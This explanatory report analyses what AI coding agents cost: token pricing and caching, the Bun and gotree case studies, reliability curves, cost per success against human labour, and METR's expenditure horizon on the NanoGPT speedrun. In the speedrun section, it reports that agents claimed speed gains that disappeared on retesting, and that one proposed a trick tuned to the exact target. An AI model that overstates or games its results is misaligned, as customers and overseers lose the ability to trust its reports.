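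A stable doubling time in past data doesn't determine what happens next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the results for the 228 tasks and finds that they describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

The past trend could also be wrong, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. If it did, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than the recorded times. METR would then be understating the horizons of recent models, which depend most on the hardest tasks, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

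## How the token bill arises

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt nearly all of gotree for $251, and the agents that translated Bun used tokens worth about $165,000. Developers charge for such runs by the token, but at different rates. With Anthropic's newest model, a token the model has already read can cost a fortieth as much as one it reads for the first time, and a two-hundredth as much as one it writes. Most of the text in a long run is text the model has read before, so the token count alone is a poor guide to the bill.

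### The parts of a bill

Fresh input is text that the model hasn't processed before, such as the shop owner's instruction or a new error message. A developer can store the results of processing text so that the model doesn't have to repeat the work at every step, and charge less when the model reuses them. This is called prompt caching, and it works only while the beginning of the record stays the same. Anthropic charges extra for storing the text, which it calls a cache write. Output is everything the model writes, including reasoning tokens, which are the working-out it produces before a tool call or an answer. Customers pay for reasoning tokens even when they can't see them.

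*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Anthropic's prices for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. A cache write costs $10 per million tokens if the stored copy lasts five minutes and $16 if it lasts an hour. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most coding, costs half as much in every category except cached input, which costs the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs 25% more than Fable for fresh input and output.

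Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, calculate the token cost of a task with this formula:

cost = (fresh input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price) + helper calls

Helper calls are requests to other models during the task, for example to check whether the agent is stuck. Li and colleagues include their cost so that a method can't look cheap just by moving work to another model. A full bill must also include cache writes, every subagent's tokens, fees for paid tools and the cost of the computers that run the agent's programs.

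Reasoning is the easiest part for customers to adjust, because developers let them set a model's effort level. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort. It scored lower at maximum effort than at the setting just below. When Li and colleagues switched five combinations of agent and model from high to low effort on a set of software repairs, costs fell by 31% to 46%, but completion rates fell by 3.6 to 10.3 percentage points.

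### Why later steps cost more

At every step, the harness sends the model the whole record of the run so far. Suppose each step adds *d* tokens to that record. The model reads *d* tokens at the first step, 2*d* at the second and *Nd* at step *N*, which makes a total of:

d + 2d + … + Nd = dN(N + 1) / 2

Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the reading. After 400 steps of 500 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read 40.1 million tokens. At $5 per million, that costs about $200. If cached text costs a tenth of that price, the 200,000 new tokens cost $1 and the other 39.9 million cost $19.95, for a total of about $21. Neither total includes output or the charge for cache writes.

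The next table includes both, at Anthropic's list prices. It assumes that the model writes 200 of the 500 tokens in each step, that all of them stay in the record, and that the stored copy never expires.

| Model | Rereading | Cache writes | Output | Total with caching | Total without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $39.90 | $2.50 | $4.00 | $46.40 | $405.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $9.98 | $2.50 | $4.00 | $16.48 | $405.00 |
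| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7.98 | $2.00 | $3.20 | $13.18 | $324.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $7.98 | $1.00 | $1.60 | $10.58 | $162.00 |

The whole fall between the first two rows comes from Anthropic's 75% cut in the price of cached input on 1 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*). In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) priced ten days of their own coding sessions and found that cached input made up 67% of the cost with Fable 5, so the cut would have halved that bill. It did not help people on a monthly subscription, who get a usage allowance instead of a bill for each token. Two days after the release, some subscribers complained of using up a five-hour allowance in as little as 15 to 20 minutes.

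The low price of rereading cached input also affects which model costs less to run. *Claude Fable and Mythos Pricing* (Aleinikov, 2026) pointed out in September that Fable's list price was twice that of Opus, but that Fable could cost less for agents because its cached input was the cheapest in Anthropic's range. Opus 5.5 has since matched that cached-input price, so it is now always cheaper for the same token usage. On FrontierCode, however, Opus 5.5 needed its maximum effort to get nearly the same score as Fable 5.2 at high effort, and it averaged $12.82 a task, almost twice as much as Fable. Since its prices are lower or equal in every category, it must have used far more tokens.

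Caching makes rereading cheaper, but the amount reread at each step still grows. An 800-step run with Fable 5.2 would cost about $42 under the same assumptions, 3.2 times as much as the 400-step run. The amount reread levels off only if the record stops growing, which is one reason harnesses use compaction or fresh sessions. If the harness clears the record every *m* steps, the total falls to dN(m + 1) / 2, which rises in proportion to the number of steps. Clearing it every 100 steps would reduce the 400-step run's total from 40.1 million tokens to 10.1 million, plus any notes each new session has to read.

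The formula also leaves out text that comes with every request, such as the harness's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. If this text were 20,000 tokens long, it would add 8 million tokens to the 400-step run. Those tokens would cost $1.60 at Fable 5.2's cached price, or $64 without caching.

Slow steps can undo the benefit of caching. If a test takes twenty minutes, a five-minute copy of the record expires before the result comes back, and the customer pays to store the record again. At step 400, storing it again costs $2 with Fable 5.2, compared with 4 cents for rereading a copy that still exists. If the copy expired at every step, the run would cost about $404, more than with no caching at all. Paying for the one-hour copy instead would add $1.20 to the $13.18.

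### The Bun bill, item by item

The Bun translation is the best large example because its published token counts are detailed enough to calculate the bill from them. Fable 5, the model that did most of the work, cost $10 per million tokens of fresh input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output.

| Kind of token | Number | Share of tokens | Cost at Fable 5 prices | Share of cost | Cost at Fable 5.2 prices |
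|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.9 billion | 7.5% | $59,000 | 36% | $47,200 |
| Reread from cache | 72 billion | 91.6% | $72,000 | 44% | $14,400 |
| Output | 690 million | 0.9% | $34,500 | 21% | $27,600 |
| Total | 78.6 billion | 100% | $165,500 | 100% | $89,200 |

The total matches the published estimate of about $165,000, so the estimate seems to leave out the surcharge for cache writes. That surcharge would have added nearly $15,000 if the agents had stored all the new input for five minutes.

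The agents wrote less than 1% of the tokens, but this text accounted for a fifth of the cost. Rereading accounted for the largest share, and without caching the run would have cost over $800,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, rereading would be only 16% of the bill, and new input would be more than half. A company that wants to cut costs in late 2026 should therefore focus more on how much new text its tools return than on how often an agent rereads a file.

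GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns, however, that a short tool response can raise the cost of the whole task if it omits something the agent needs and has to request separately. In the 400-step example, cutting 1,000 tokens from a tool's response halfway through the run saves about 5 cents with Fable 5.2, mostly because the model won't reread those tokens 200 times. One extra call at the same point also costs about 5 cents, so a single follow-up request cancels the saving.

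### Subagents, tools and machines

A subagent starts with its own short record, so each of its steps is cheap. Suppose the 400-step job also needs 50,000 tokens of background about the project. One agent using Fable 5.2 would cost about $17.70. Four subagents doing 100 steps each would cost about $13.10, even though each has to store the background separately. This estimate assumes that the four subagents need only 400 steps in total, but in practice they often need more. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, subagents roughly tripled the cost.

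In *Token Savings in Practice*, the developer akulakov found from two months of records that subagents sent 48% of the messages but accounted for only 15% of the cost. akulakov still advises against using them for ordinary development work, because each one has to write the shared context to the cache again, which costs 10 to 20 times as much as rereading it. The gap has since widened. A five-minute cache write now costs 50 times as much as a cached read with Fable 5.2, and 25 times as much with Opus 5.5.

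Subagents that work for a long time also lose the advantage of a short record. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by a developer called rulestack, describes a single instruction that kept an agent busy for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived subagents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, an average of about 106 million each, compared with 79.8 million for the developer's entire median run. The price of a run depends heavily on how many of its tokens are cached reads, which made up 97% of the median run. The 23-hour run would have cost $713 if every token had been a cached read at $0.20 per million, the cheapest case, and about $28,500 if every token had been charged at Fable 5.2's price for fresh input.

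Coordination can be cheap. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the Advisor, which assigned experiments to the Workers, accounted for 1.2% to 2.3% of the model cost. The equivalent agent in SwarmResearch accounted for 6% to 7%. Using 15 Workers instead of one also cut the elapsed time by a factor of about seven for the same number of tokens. Anthropic's fast mode also saves time, producing tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

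Agents also need computers to run their programs and tests. This costs almost nothing extra on a developer's laptop, but many companies run agents on rented machines. Pike argues in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that these cloud agents get expensive because they make it easy to start many jobs at once, cost more than a laptop for the same work, and can make waste hard to notice. Pike also objects to an OpenAI account that put the cost of a failed exploration at nearly zero, pointing out that OpenAI's employees don't pay for their tokens. Published bills for agents mostly cover only tokens, so they probably understate the cost of jobs that need heavy computing, such as training a model.

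### Repeated work and failed tasks

Li and colleagues looked for avoidable spending in 60 repair tasks from SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from past bugs in public software projects. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten tasks from each of six projects.

The agent remembered nothing from previous tasks, so it had to relearn things such as how to run a project's tests. Once an agent had done at least five tasks in a project, 30% of its tool calls in the next task repeated an action from an earlier one. Only 7% matched actions from a different project, so most of the repetition was specific to the project rather than routine commands. The harness also sent the model descriptions of 23 tools at every step. The agent never called 16 of them, and three tools accounted for 98% of its calls.

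Failed tasks cost about 2.4 times as much as successful ones on average. The agent failed ten of the 60 tasks, or 17%, but those ten accounted for 32% of the spending. This fits the rereading formula, because a stuck agent tends to run longer and the last steps cost the most. In the 400-step example, the last quarter of the steps accounts for 44% of the reading.

A failure is much harder to recognise while it is happening. In one project, failed runs averaged 45 steps and successful ones 20, so a step limit could have saved money. In another, the averages were 36 and 31, and the same limit would have stopped many successful runs. Repeated errors were no better as a signal. Just over half of spending came after a run had hit the same error twice, but 36 of the 50 successful runs also repeated an error and then recovered.

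Li and colleagues' system, TokenEconomizer, monitors an agent from outside and learns from its earlier tasks in the same project. It adds short notes about the project to the instructions, such as which command runs the tests, and removes a note when later tasks contradict it. It hides tools the agent doesn't use but restores the full set every five tasks in case one has become useful. It also checks for runs that seem stuck. If a second model confirms that the agent is making no progress, TokenEconomizer first prompts the agent to try something else and ends the run only if the problem returns.

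Across 277 SWE-Bench tasks, TokenEconomizer reduced costs by 18.4% to 30.9%, after counting the cost of its own model calls. The share of tasks completed rose in four of the five combinations of agent and model and fell by one percentage point in the other. Most projects cost more at first, when TokenEconomizer had nothing to learn from, but all six were cheaper overall by the sixth task.

Li and colleagues also tested each part alone with Claude Code. Hiding tools saved 13% to 18% and the notes saved 12% to 14%, while stopping stuck runs saved only 5% to 7%. Failures took nearly a third of the money, but most of that could not be saved because nobody could tell early enough which runs would fail. Stopping stuck runs may save even less in ordinary work, because TokenEconomizer learned how long a successful run should be from the benchmark's automatic grades, and most companies have no such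 grade for each task.

The benefit also depended on how much the tasks had in common. Savings were 16% to 21% on web development projects, where each task built on the last, but 6% to 9% on a search for security flaws in 100 separate projects. Ready-made tools that do the same thing in every project were even less reliable. One called Serena, which helps agents navigate code, cut costs by 15% in one project and raised them by 31% in another.

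Some of the spending depends on the customer's instructions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared ways of specifying the same coding tasks and found that a careful specification used substantially fewer tokens for some of them. It also found that a cheap trial could predict what a new task would cost. Checking the work adds to the bill too. *Tokenomics* (Shihab, 2026) analysed 30 tasks by ChatDev, a system in which several agents play different roles in a software company, and found that code review took 59% of the tokens. The review may still be worth paying for, since a faulty program delivered cheaply may cost more to repair later.

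### Runs that keep spending

An agent stuck on a small repair might waste a few dollars, but a long run with no spending limit can waste most of the money spent on it. One CORAL run used 77% of its tokens after its last improvement. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one of their long runs costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, which is why they ran most of their comparisons only once.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that the cost per token doesn't show whether an agent is doing useful work or stuck in a runaway loop. Token use can be high even when no work is being done, because an agent that repeatedly declares itself finished rereads its record each time.

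The simplest protection is a fixed limit on tokens or money. It caps the bill, but it will also end some runs that were about to succeed, after the customer has paid nearly the full price. Stopping a run after a set time without measurable progress would have suited CORAL better, since every solution to its tasks received a score. If a job has no automatic score, somebody has to check the work at intervals and decide whether to continue.

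### Cheaper answers and bigger jobs

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% every three months. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

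These figures already allow for changes in the number of tokens, because Epoch AI measured the cost of answering a question rather than the price of a token. At each date, it looked for the cheapest model that reached the score. Customers therefore get the full 13-fold fall only if they switch to cheaper models as they appear and don't give them harder tasks. Prices for the newest models fall more slowly. Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Fable 5.1 and was priced 20% lower.

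The cost of a given level of performance also falls fastest when that level is new. At first it falls by 66% in three months, a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, a company that can delay a job by a few months may save more by waiting than by redesigning its harness.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall in price ranges from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold. Epoch AI's estimate rests on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, described in full in Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*. None of these benchmarks involves an agent working for hours, and a model that answers science questions cheaply may still get stuck when working on a large program.

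Meanwhile, people are giving agents jobs that use far more tokens. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that a coding agent uses 10 to 50 times as many tokens on a task as a basic chat message does. That figure compares two kinds of use, and nobody seems to have published good data on how tokens per job have changed over time, but individual cases suggest the number is rising. OpenAI's design tool took 13 million tokens in early 2026 and the Bun translation took 78.6 billion in May, although the two developers may have counted rereading differently. Newer models can also work longer before they stop, as Lyu and colleagues found with GPT-6.1 Sol.

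Longer runs can cancel a 13-fold price cut. A run only 3.6 times as long involves about 13 times as much rereading, because rereading grows with the square of the number of steps. With caching, making the 400-step example that much longer would raise its whole bill about ninefold.

Total use is growing too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates that the capacity of AI chips for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year and that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Neither estimate measures what a typical job costs, but developers wouldn't need to expand so quickly if customers were only doing last year's work for a thirteenth of the price.

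Two readers of Epoch AI's newsletter doubted that the 13-fold figure describes the cost of real work. One argued that investors are partly subsidizing current prices by covering AI companies' large losses, so prices could fall more slowly, or even rise, once the companies have to make a profit. The other pointed out that finishing a job also takes retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected the cost of a completed task to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. The second objection probably matters more for long runs, because a person's time to review a program doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year. Review will therefore make up a growing share of the cost as tokens get cheaper.

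## When an agent costs less than a person

Cost per success, the expected spending needed to get one acceptable result, adds the cost of checks and failed attempts to the token bill:

cost per success = (c + v) / p

Here *c* is the cost of one run (including everything on the token bill), *v* is the cost of checking the result, and *p* is the chance that the run succeeds. Suppose a run costs $30, a check costs $20 and one run in four succeeds. On average, the customer needs four attempts and pays $200 for each good result.

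The formula assumes that the customer keeps trying until a result passes. Many would instead try the agent once and give the job to a person if it fails. If the person charges *H*, this plan costs *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average, which is less than *H* exactly when (*c* + *v*)/*p* is less than *H*. So even a customer who never retries can use the formula to decide whether an agent is worth trying.

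### A half-life for agents

A company can estimate the two costs from past runs, but the chance of success depends heavily on the length of the task. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule. An agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human-equivalent time, however far it has already got:

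p = 2^(−t/T)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, which METR estimates from timed tasks. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive material. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

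Under this rule, an agent with an 8-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 2 hours 35 minutes, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 7 minutes. Using METR's original doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated that agents would reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reached 50%. With the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the gap would be about 22 months.

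Suppose this agent competes with a programmer who charges $100 an hour, and that running the agent and checking its work each cost $10 for every hour the task would take the programmer. For a 4-hour task, a run and a check cost $80 and the chance of success is 71%, so each success costs about $113, compared with $400 for the programmer. For a 24-hour task, a run and a check cost $480 and only one run in eight succeeds, so each success costs $3,840, compared with $2,400 for the programmer.

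The two prices are equal for a task of 18.6 hours. In general, if a person costs *w* an hour and a run and its check together cost *a* per human-equivalent hour:

break-even length = T × log₂(w / a)

Cheaper tokens would change the break-even length little. Even if runs were free, it would rise only to 26.6 hours, because the checks would still cost $10 an hour. Doubling the agent's horizon to 16 hours would raise it to 37 hours.

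### Past the horizon

Ord presented the rule as roughly true of METR's tasks. It fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implied that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet METR had measured a quarter (15 minutes and 59 minutes). The rule didn't fit people as well. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and still on more than a fifth of 12-hour ones, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

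Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, *k*, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

p = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is Ord's rule when *k* is 1. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Hamilton's estimates of *k* as between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord found this convincing, and now thinks agents do better than they would at a constant failure rate on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

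The table shows the cost of the same example under three curves. The Weibull column uses a *k* of 0.7. The last column uses METR's type of curve, with a slope that halves the odds of success each time the task doubles in length.

| Task length | Person | Agent, constant failure rate | Agent, Weibull curve | Agent, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $400 | $113 | $123 | $120 |
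| 8 hours | $800 | $320 | $320 | $320 |
| 24 hours | $2,400 | $3,840 | $2,140 | $1,920 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $25,600 | $6,790 | $4,800 |
| Break-even length | | 18.6 hours | About 27 hours | 32 hours |

For tasks up to the agent's horizon, the choice of curve hardly matters, because the agent is much cheaper than a person under all three. For the 24-hour task, whether the agent is cheaper depends on the curve. For a task that takes a person a working week, the agent costs more under all three curves, but the estimates range from 20% more to more than six times as much. A company whose agent has an 8-hour horizon therefore has reason to doubt any precise cost estimate for a job several times that long.

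### After the first failure

The formula treats every attempt at a task as having the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. METR's repeated runs contradict this, because the tasks near GPT-5's horizon split about equally into ones it always solved, ones it never solved and ones with mixed results.

Suppose an 8-hour task comes from a mixture like GPT-5's, and the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. The first attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the task is probably one that the agent always fails, so a second attempt has only a one in six chance. Since a run and a check cost $160, each success on a second attempt costs $960 on average, more than the programmer's $800. It is therefore cheaper for the customer to try the agent once and, if it fails, give the task to the programmer, at an average cost of $560. That saves $240, half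 of the $480 saving that the formula predicts for unlimited retries.

An agent that has completed the task once has a five in six chance of completing it again, so a company that needs the same job done every month can learn as much from one success as from one failure. Retrying after a failure should be more useful if the customer first changes something, such as the model or an unclear instruction.

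The formula also assumes that checks catch every failure. If a check misses one failure in ten, about 4% of the results the customer accepts on the 4-hour task will be faulty. The figure rises to 41% on the 24-hour task, where Ord's rule gives a one in eight chance of success, because there are many more failures for the check to miss. Long tasks need better checks as well as more attempts, and a fixed price of $10 an hour probably understates what those checks cost.

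### Splitting a 24-hour task

Under Ord's rule, an agent has a one-in-eight chance of finishing a 24-hour task without a mistake, and dividing the task into six 4-hour parts doesn't change that. But if somebody checks each part before the next starts, a mistake in the fifth part wastes $80 instead of $480. Including retries, each part costs $113 on average, so the whole job costs $679 instead of $3,840.

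That is $1,721 less than the programmer would charge. The saving would cover nearly three hours of a programmer's time on each part, to define it and fit it to the others. Those hours may well be necessary, because agents working on separate parts can leave out something that several parts need.

Splitting a long task may also make each step easier. Zhao tested this with chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous answer. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with longer chains.

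Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long chain as a separate task, starting from the correct midpoint. Its error rate fell to about the level of an ordinary 24-step chain. Much of the original drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens. The experiment used small models and an artificial task with no tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to programming. It also depended on a midpoint known to be correct.

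Zhao's paper also shows that a declining failure rate like the one in Hamilton's curve can arise even if the risk of failure stays constant within every task, because mixing easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that risk declines within a task, although the analysis depends on assumptions that METR's data can't fully test. A customer therefore can't assume that an agent is less likely to fail because it has already worked well for ten hours.

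### Gotree at $100 an hour

An engineer might need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, that would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, or 32 to 271 times the $251 that the agent's near-perfect copy cost.

The $251 is *c*, the cost of one attempt, not the cost per success. Under MirrorCode's rule, no copy of gotree succeeded, so the formula gives no finite cost per success. If a near-perfect copy counted as a success, half of all attempts produced one and checking were free, each success would cost $502. The agent would still cost less than the low estimate for the engineer if only one in 31 attempts succeeded.

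But checking is free only because the benchmark came with 2,001 tests and a working original. If a company had neither, a programmer would have to read the agent's code. If the copy were about as long as the original's 16,000 lines, reading it at 400 lines an hour would take 40 hours and cost $4,000. Each attempt would then cost $4,251, almost all of it for the reviewer. With a 50% chance of success, the cost per success would be $8,502, slightly more than the low estimate for the engineer but far below the high one.

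The comparison also leaves out the earlier work on documentation and tests, as the prices of vinext and Bun did. An engineer who had spent weeks on the program would understand it and could maintain it, but nobody in the company would know the code after the agent's run. Nobody needed to buy a copy of gotree, because the original is free. The price ratio is good evidence that computing is cheap compared with programmers when the description and tests already exist.

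### Is an hour of agent work getting more expensive?

METR's horizons show what agents can do when cost is hardly a constraint. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked how the cost per hour of human-equivalent work changes as horizons grow. If a new model handles tasks three times as long at three times the price, it is as competitive with people as the old one. If the price rises faster than the task length, the newest agents become less competitive even as their horizons grow, and practical use will fall further behind METR's trend.

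METR had published a chart of the horizons several models reached at different levels of spending. The cost of human labor rose roughly in line with task length, at a minimum of about $120 an hour. The models' horizons eventually stopped growing however much METR spent. For each model, Ord found the "sweet spot", the point at which an hour of work was cheapest. The hourly cost at that point ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3.

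Near the limits of their ability, the models cost far more. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour ones, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but listed several weaknesses, including that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices for some OpenAI models from those of the older o1, so the cost figures for those models could be several times too high.

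Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues in reply that a higher cost doesn't by itself make agents less competitive, since a two-day job should cost more than a two-hour one, whoever does it. The cost relative to a person rises only if the agent spends more on the same amount of work. According to the post, most progress in 2025 probably came without such a rise, though there were exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

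A longer analysis on the same blog, linked in the discussion of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, tested this on METR's data. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon and divided the token cost by what a person would have cost. The typical ratio for recent leading models was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of what a person would cost, horizons doubled about every three months.

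The analysis also explains why Ord's figures were so much higher. On METR's chart, every task has the same spending limit. Raising the limit lets a model finish a few very long tasks, which lengthens its estimated horizon. Ord divided the limit by the horizon, but most tasks near the horizon cost much less than the limit. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but its estimated horizon reached that range only when the limit was above $10.

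This reply is more convincing than Ord's original estimate because it uses the cost of individual runs and covers newer models. But a ratio based on successful runs leaves out the money spent on failed ones, and including that money raised the figure noticeably for o1 and o3. Agents may also succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap. The ratio leaves out the cost of checking too. If runs in the earlier example cost $3 per human-equivalent hour instead of $10, the break-even length would rise from 18.6 hours to 23.5, and checking would make up more than three-quarters of the cost.

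Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, so his analysis leaves out the later fall in price as cheaper models catch up.

### Where two spending curves cross

Cost per success suits tasks that either succeed or fail. For open-ended work, such as making a program faster, it is more useful to measure how much improvement a given budget buys. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

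The idea builds on 2024 results from RE-Bench, which showed agents ahead of people on small budgets and behind on large ones. The benchmark's developers published both curves but didn't use the point where they cross to measure ability. METR explains the pattern by comparing it to apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low apples fills its first basket quickly, but a second, identical agent finds the low branches empty. In the same way, running a successful $1,000 agent twice doesn't double the gain.

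METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of progress made by people, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to achieve speed improvements that added up to 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled up its answers because they were lower than the contributors' own. Together, the estimates suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours. METR valued that time at $150 an hour and rounded the total to $2,500. The figure leaves out the contributors' computing costs, which were modest, and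 most of the earlier research they drew on.

METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a record from March 2026. Each agent had constant access to 32 H100 chips, and experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the experiments would have cost much less with a better harness.

Training times vary a little between attempts, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will record progress even if none of them is better. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave both models an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

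| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gained after retesting | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Share of the gain the maintainer would accept | About 60% | About 50% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $2,500 per 1%, people would have achieved Opus 4.8's whole 1.5% gain for $3,750, so METR doubts that cheaper experiments would change the result much. The agent would reach that gain sooner, but the horizon couldn't pass $3,750 unless the agent also found more improvements. METR estimates that people's work on the contest has cost $250,000, and even $3,300 is only about 1% of that.

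The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two models' ideas were good enough to include, but those ideas accounted for less than 70% of the speedup. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its training data, which the agent found by studying its own timing logs. The maintainer rejected another of the model's ideas, which was to stop updating part of the network once training came very close to the target. This saved time in the speedrun but depended too closely on the exact target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models.

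If we count only the accepted share, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.9%, which people would have delivered for $2,250. If its run used the full $10,000, the agent cost more than four times as much. A customer who stopped the run earlier would have got more for their money, because agents tend to make most of their progress early.

The horizons in dollars depend heavily on METR's rough estimate of what people need, as the last two rows of the table show. The models might also have remembered later records from their training data, although none of the six showed knowledge of anything after the March 2026 record. In earlier tests that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 recalled later improvements by name, so METR excluded those runs.

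METR recommends switching from an agent to a person once another dollar would buy more improvement from the person, and calls the money saved up to that point the cost saving. The switch comes well before the curves cross, so a customer shouldn't plan to spend the whole expenditure horizon on the agent. METR's experiment tested agents only on their own, so it can't show whether a contributor working with an agent would have done better than either alone.

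## How far the coding evidence carries over

Anyone could time the program in the NanoGPT speedrun to see whether an agent had made it faster. Bun came with a million individual checks and gotree with 2,001 tests. Most work people do on computers has no comparable way to measure success, so coding agents' success could be a poor guide to how they would do as analysts, editors or administrators.

### What a programming task supplies

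Suppose the shop owner from the invoice example also asks the agent to write to customers who haven't paid and get the money without losing them as customers. The agent can find the unpaid invoices and draft polite letters. But it can't run a test on a letter, and the owner may wait weeks to learn whether it worked. The owner also knows things that aren't in any file, such as which customer always pays late and which one is about to place a big order.

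The repair job was easier in all these respects. The instruction defined success, the tests returned results within seconds, and nearly everything the agent needed was in one folder. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly describes METR's tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified.

Xu and colleagues separate two of these differences. Openness is how much of the relevant information and rules an agent has to discover while it works. Persistence is whether the agent remains responsible for later events after it delivers a result. The letters are high in both, because customers will reply, dispute the amount or promise to pay in March. Most coding benchmarks are low in persistence, because the agent hands over a program and a computer grades it.

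Training probably widens the gap between coding and other work. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, attributes progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. This method suits programming because a computer can check millions of attempts. It is much harder to apply to new research directions, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

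Even within programming, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. METR has also suggested two reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's older tasks. One is that MirrorCode gives them a precise, checkable specification, and the other is that AI companies may already train on similar tasks. These reasons are hard to tell apart because tasks with precise specifications are also the easiest to train on. If training is the main cause, companies could close much of the gap between programming and other work by finding ways to train on letters and reports, but if agents need the specification itself, customers will have to keep writing one.

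### Requests from OpenAI's researchers

The evidence closest to benchmarks comes from real tasks that programmers and researchers give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed tasks that the company's researchers gave them.

| Estimated human time for the task | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
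|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
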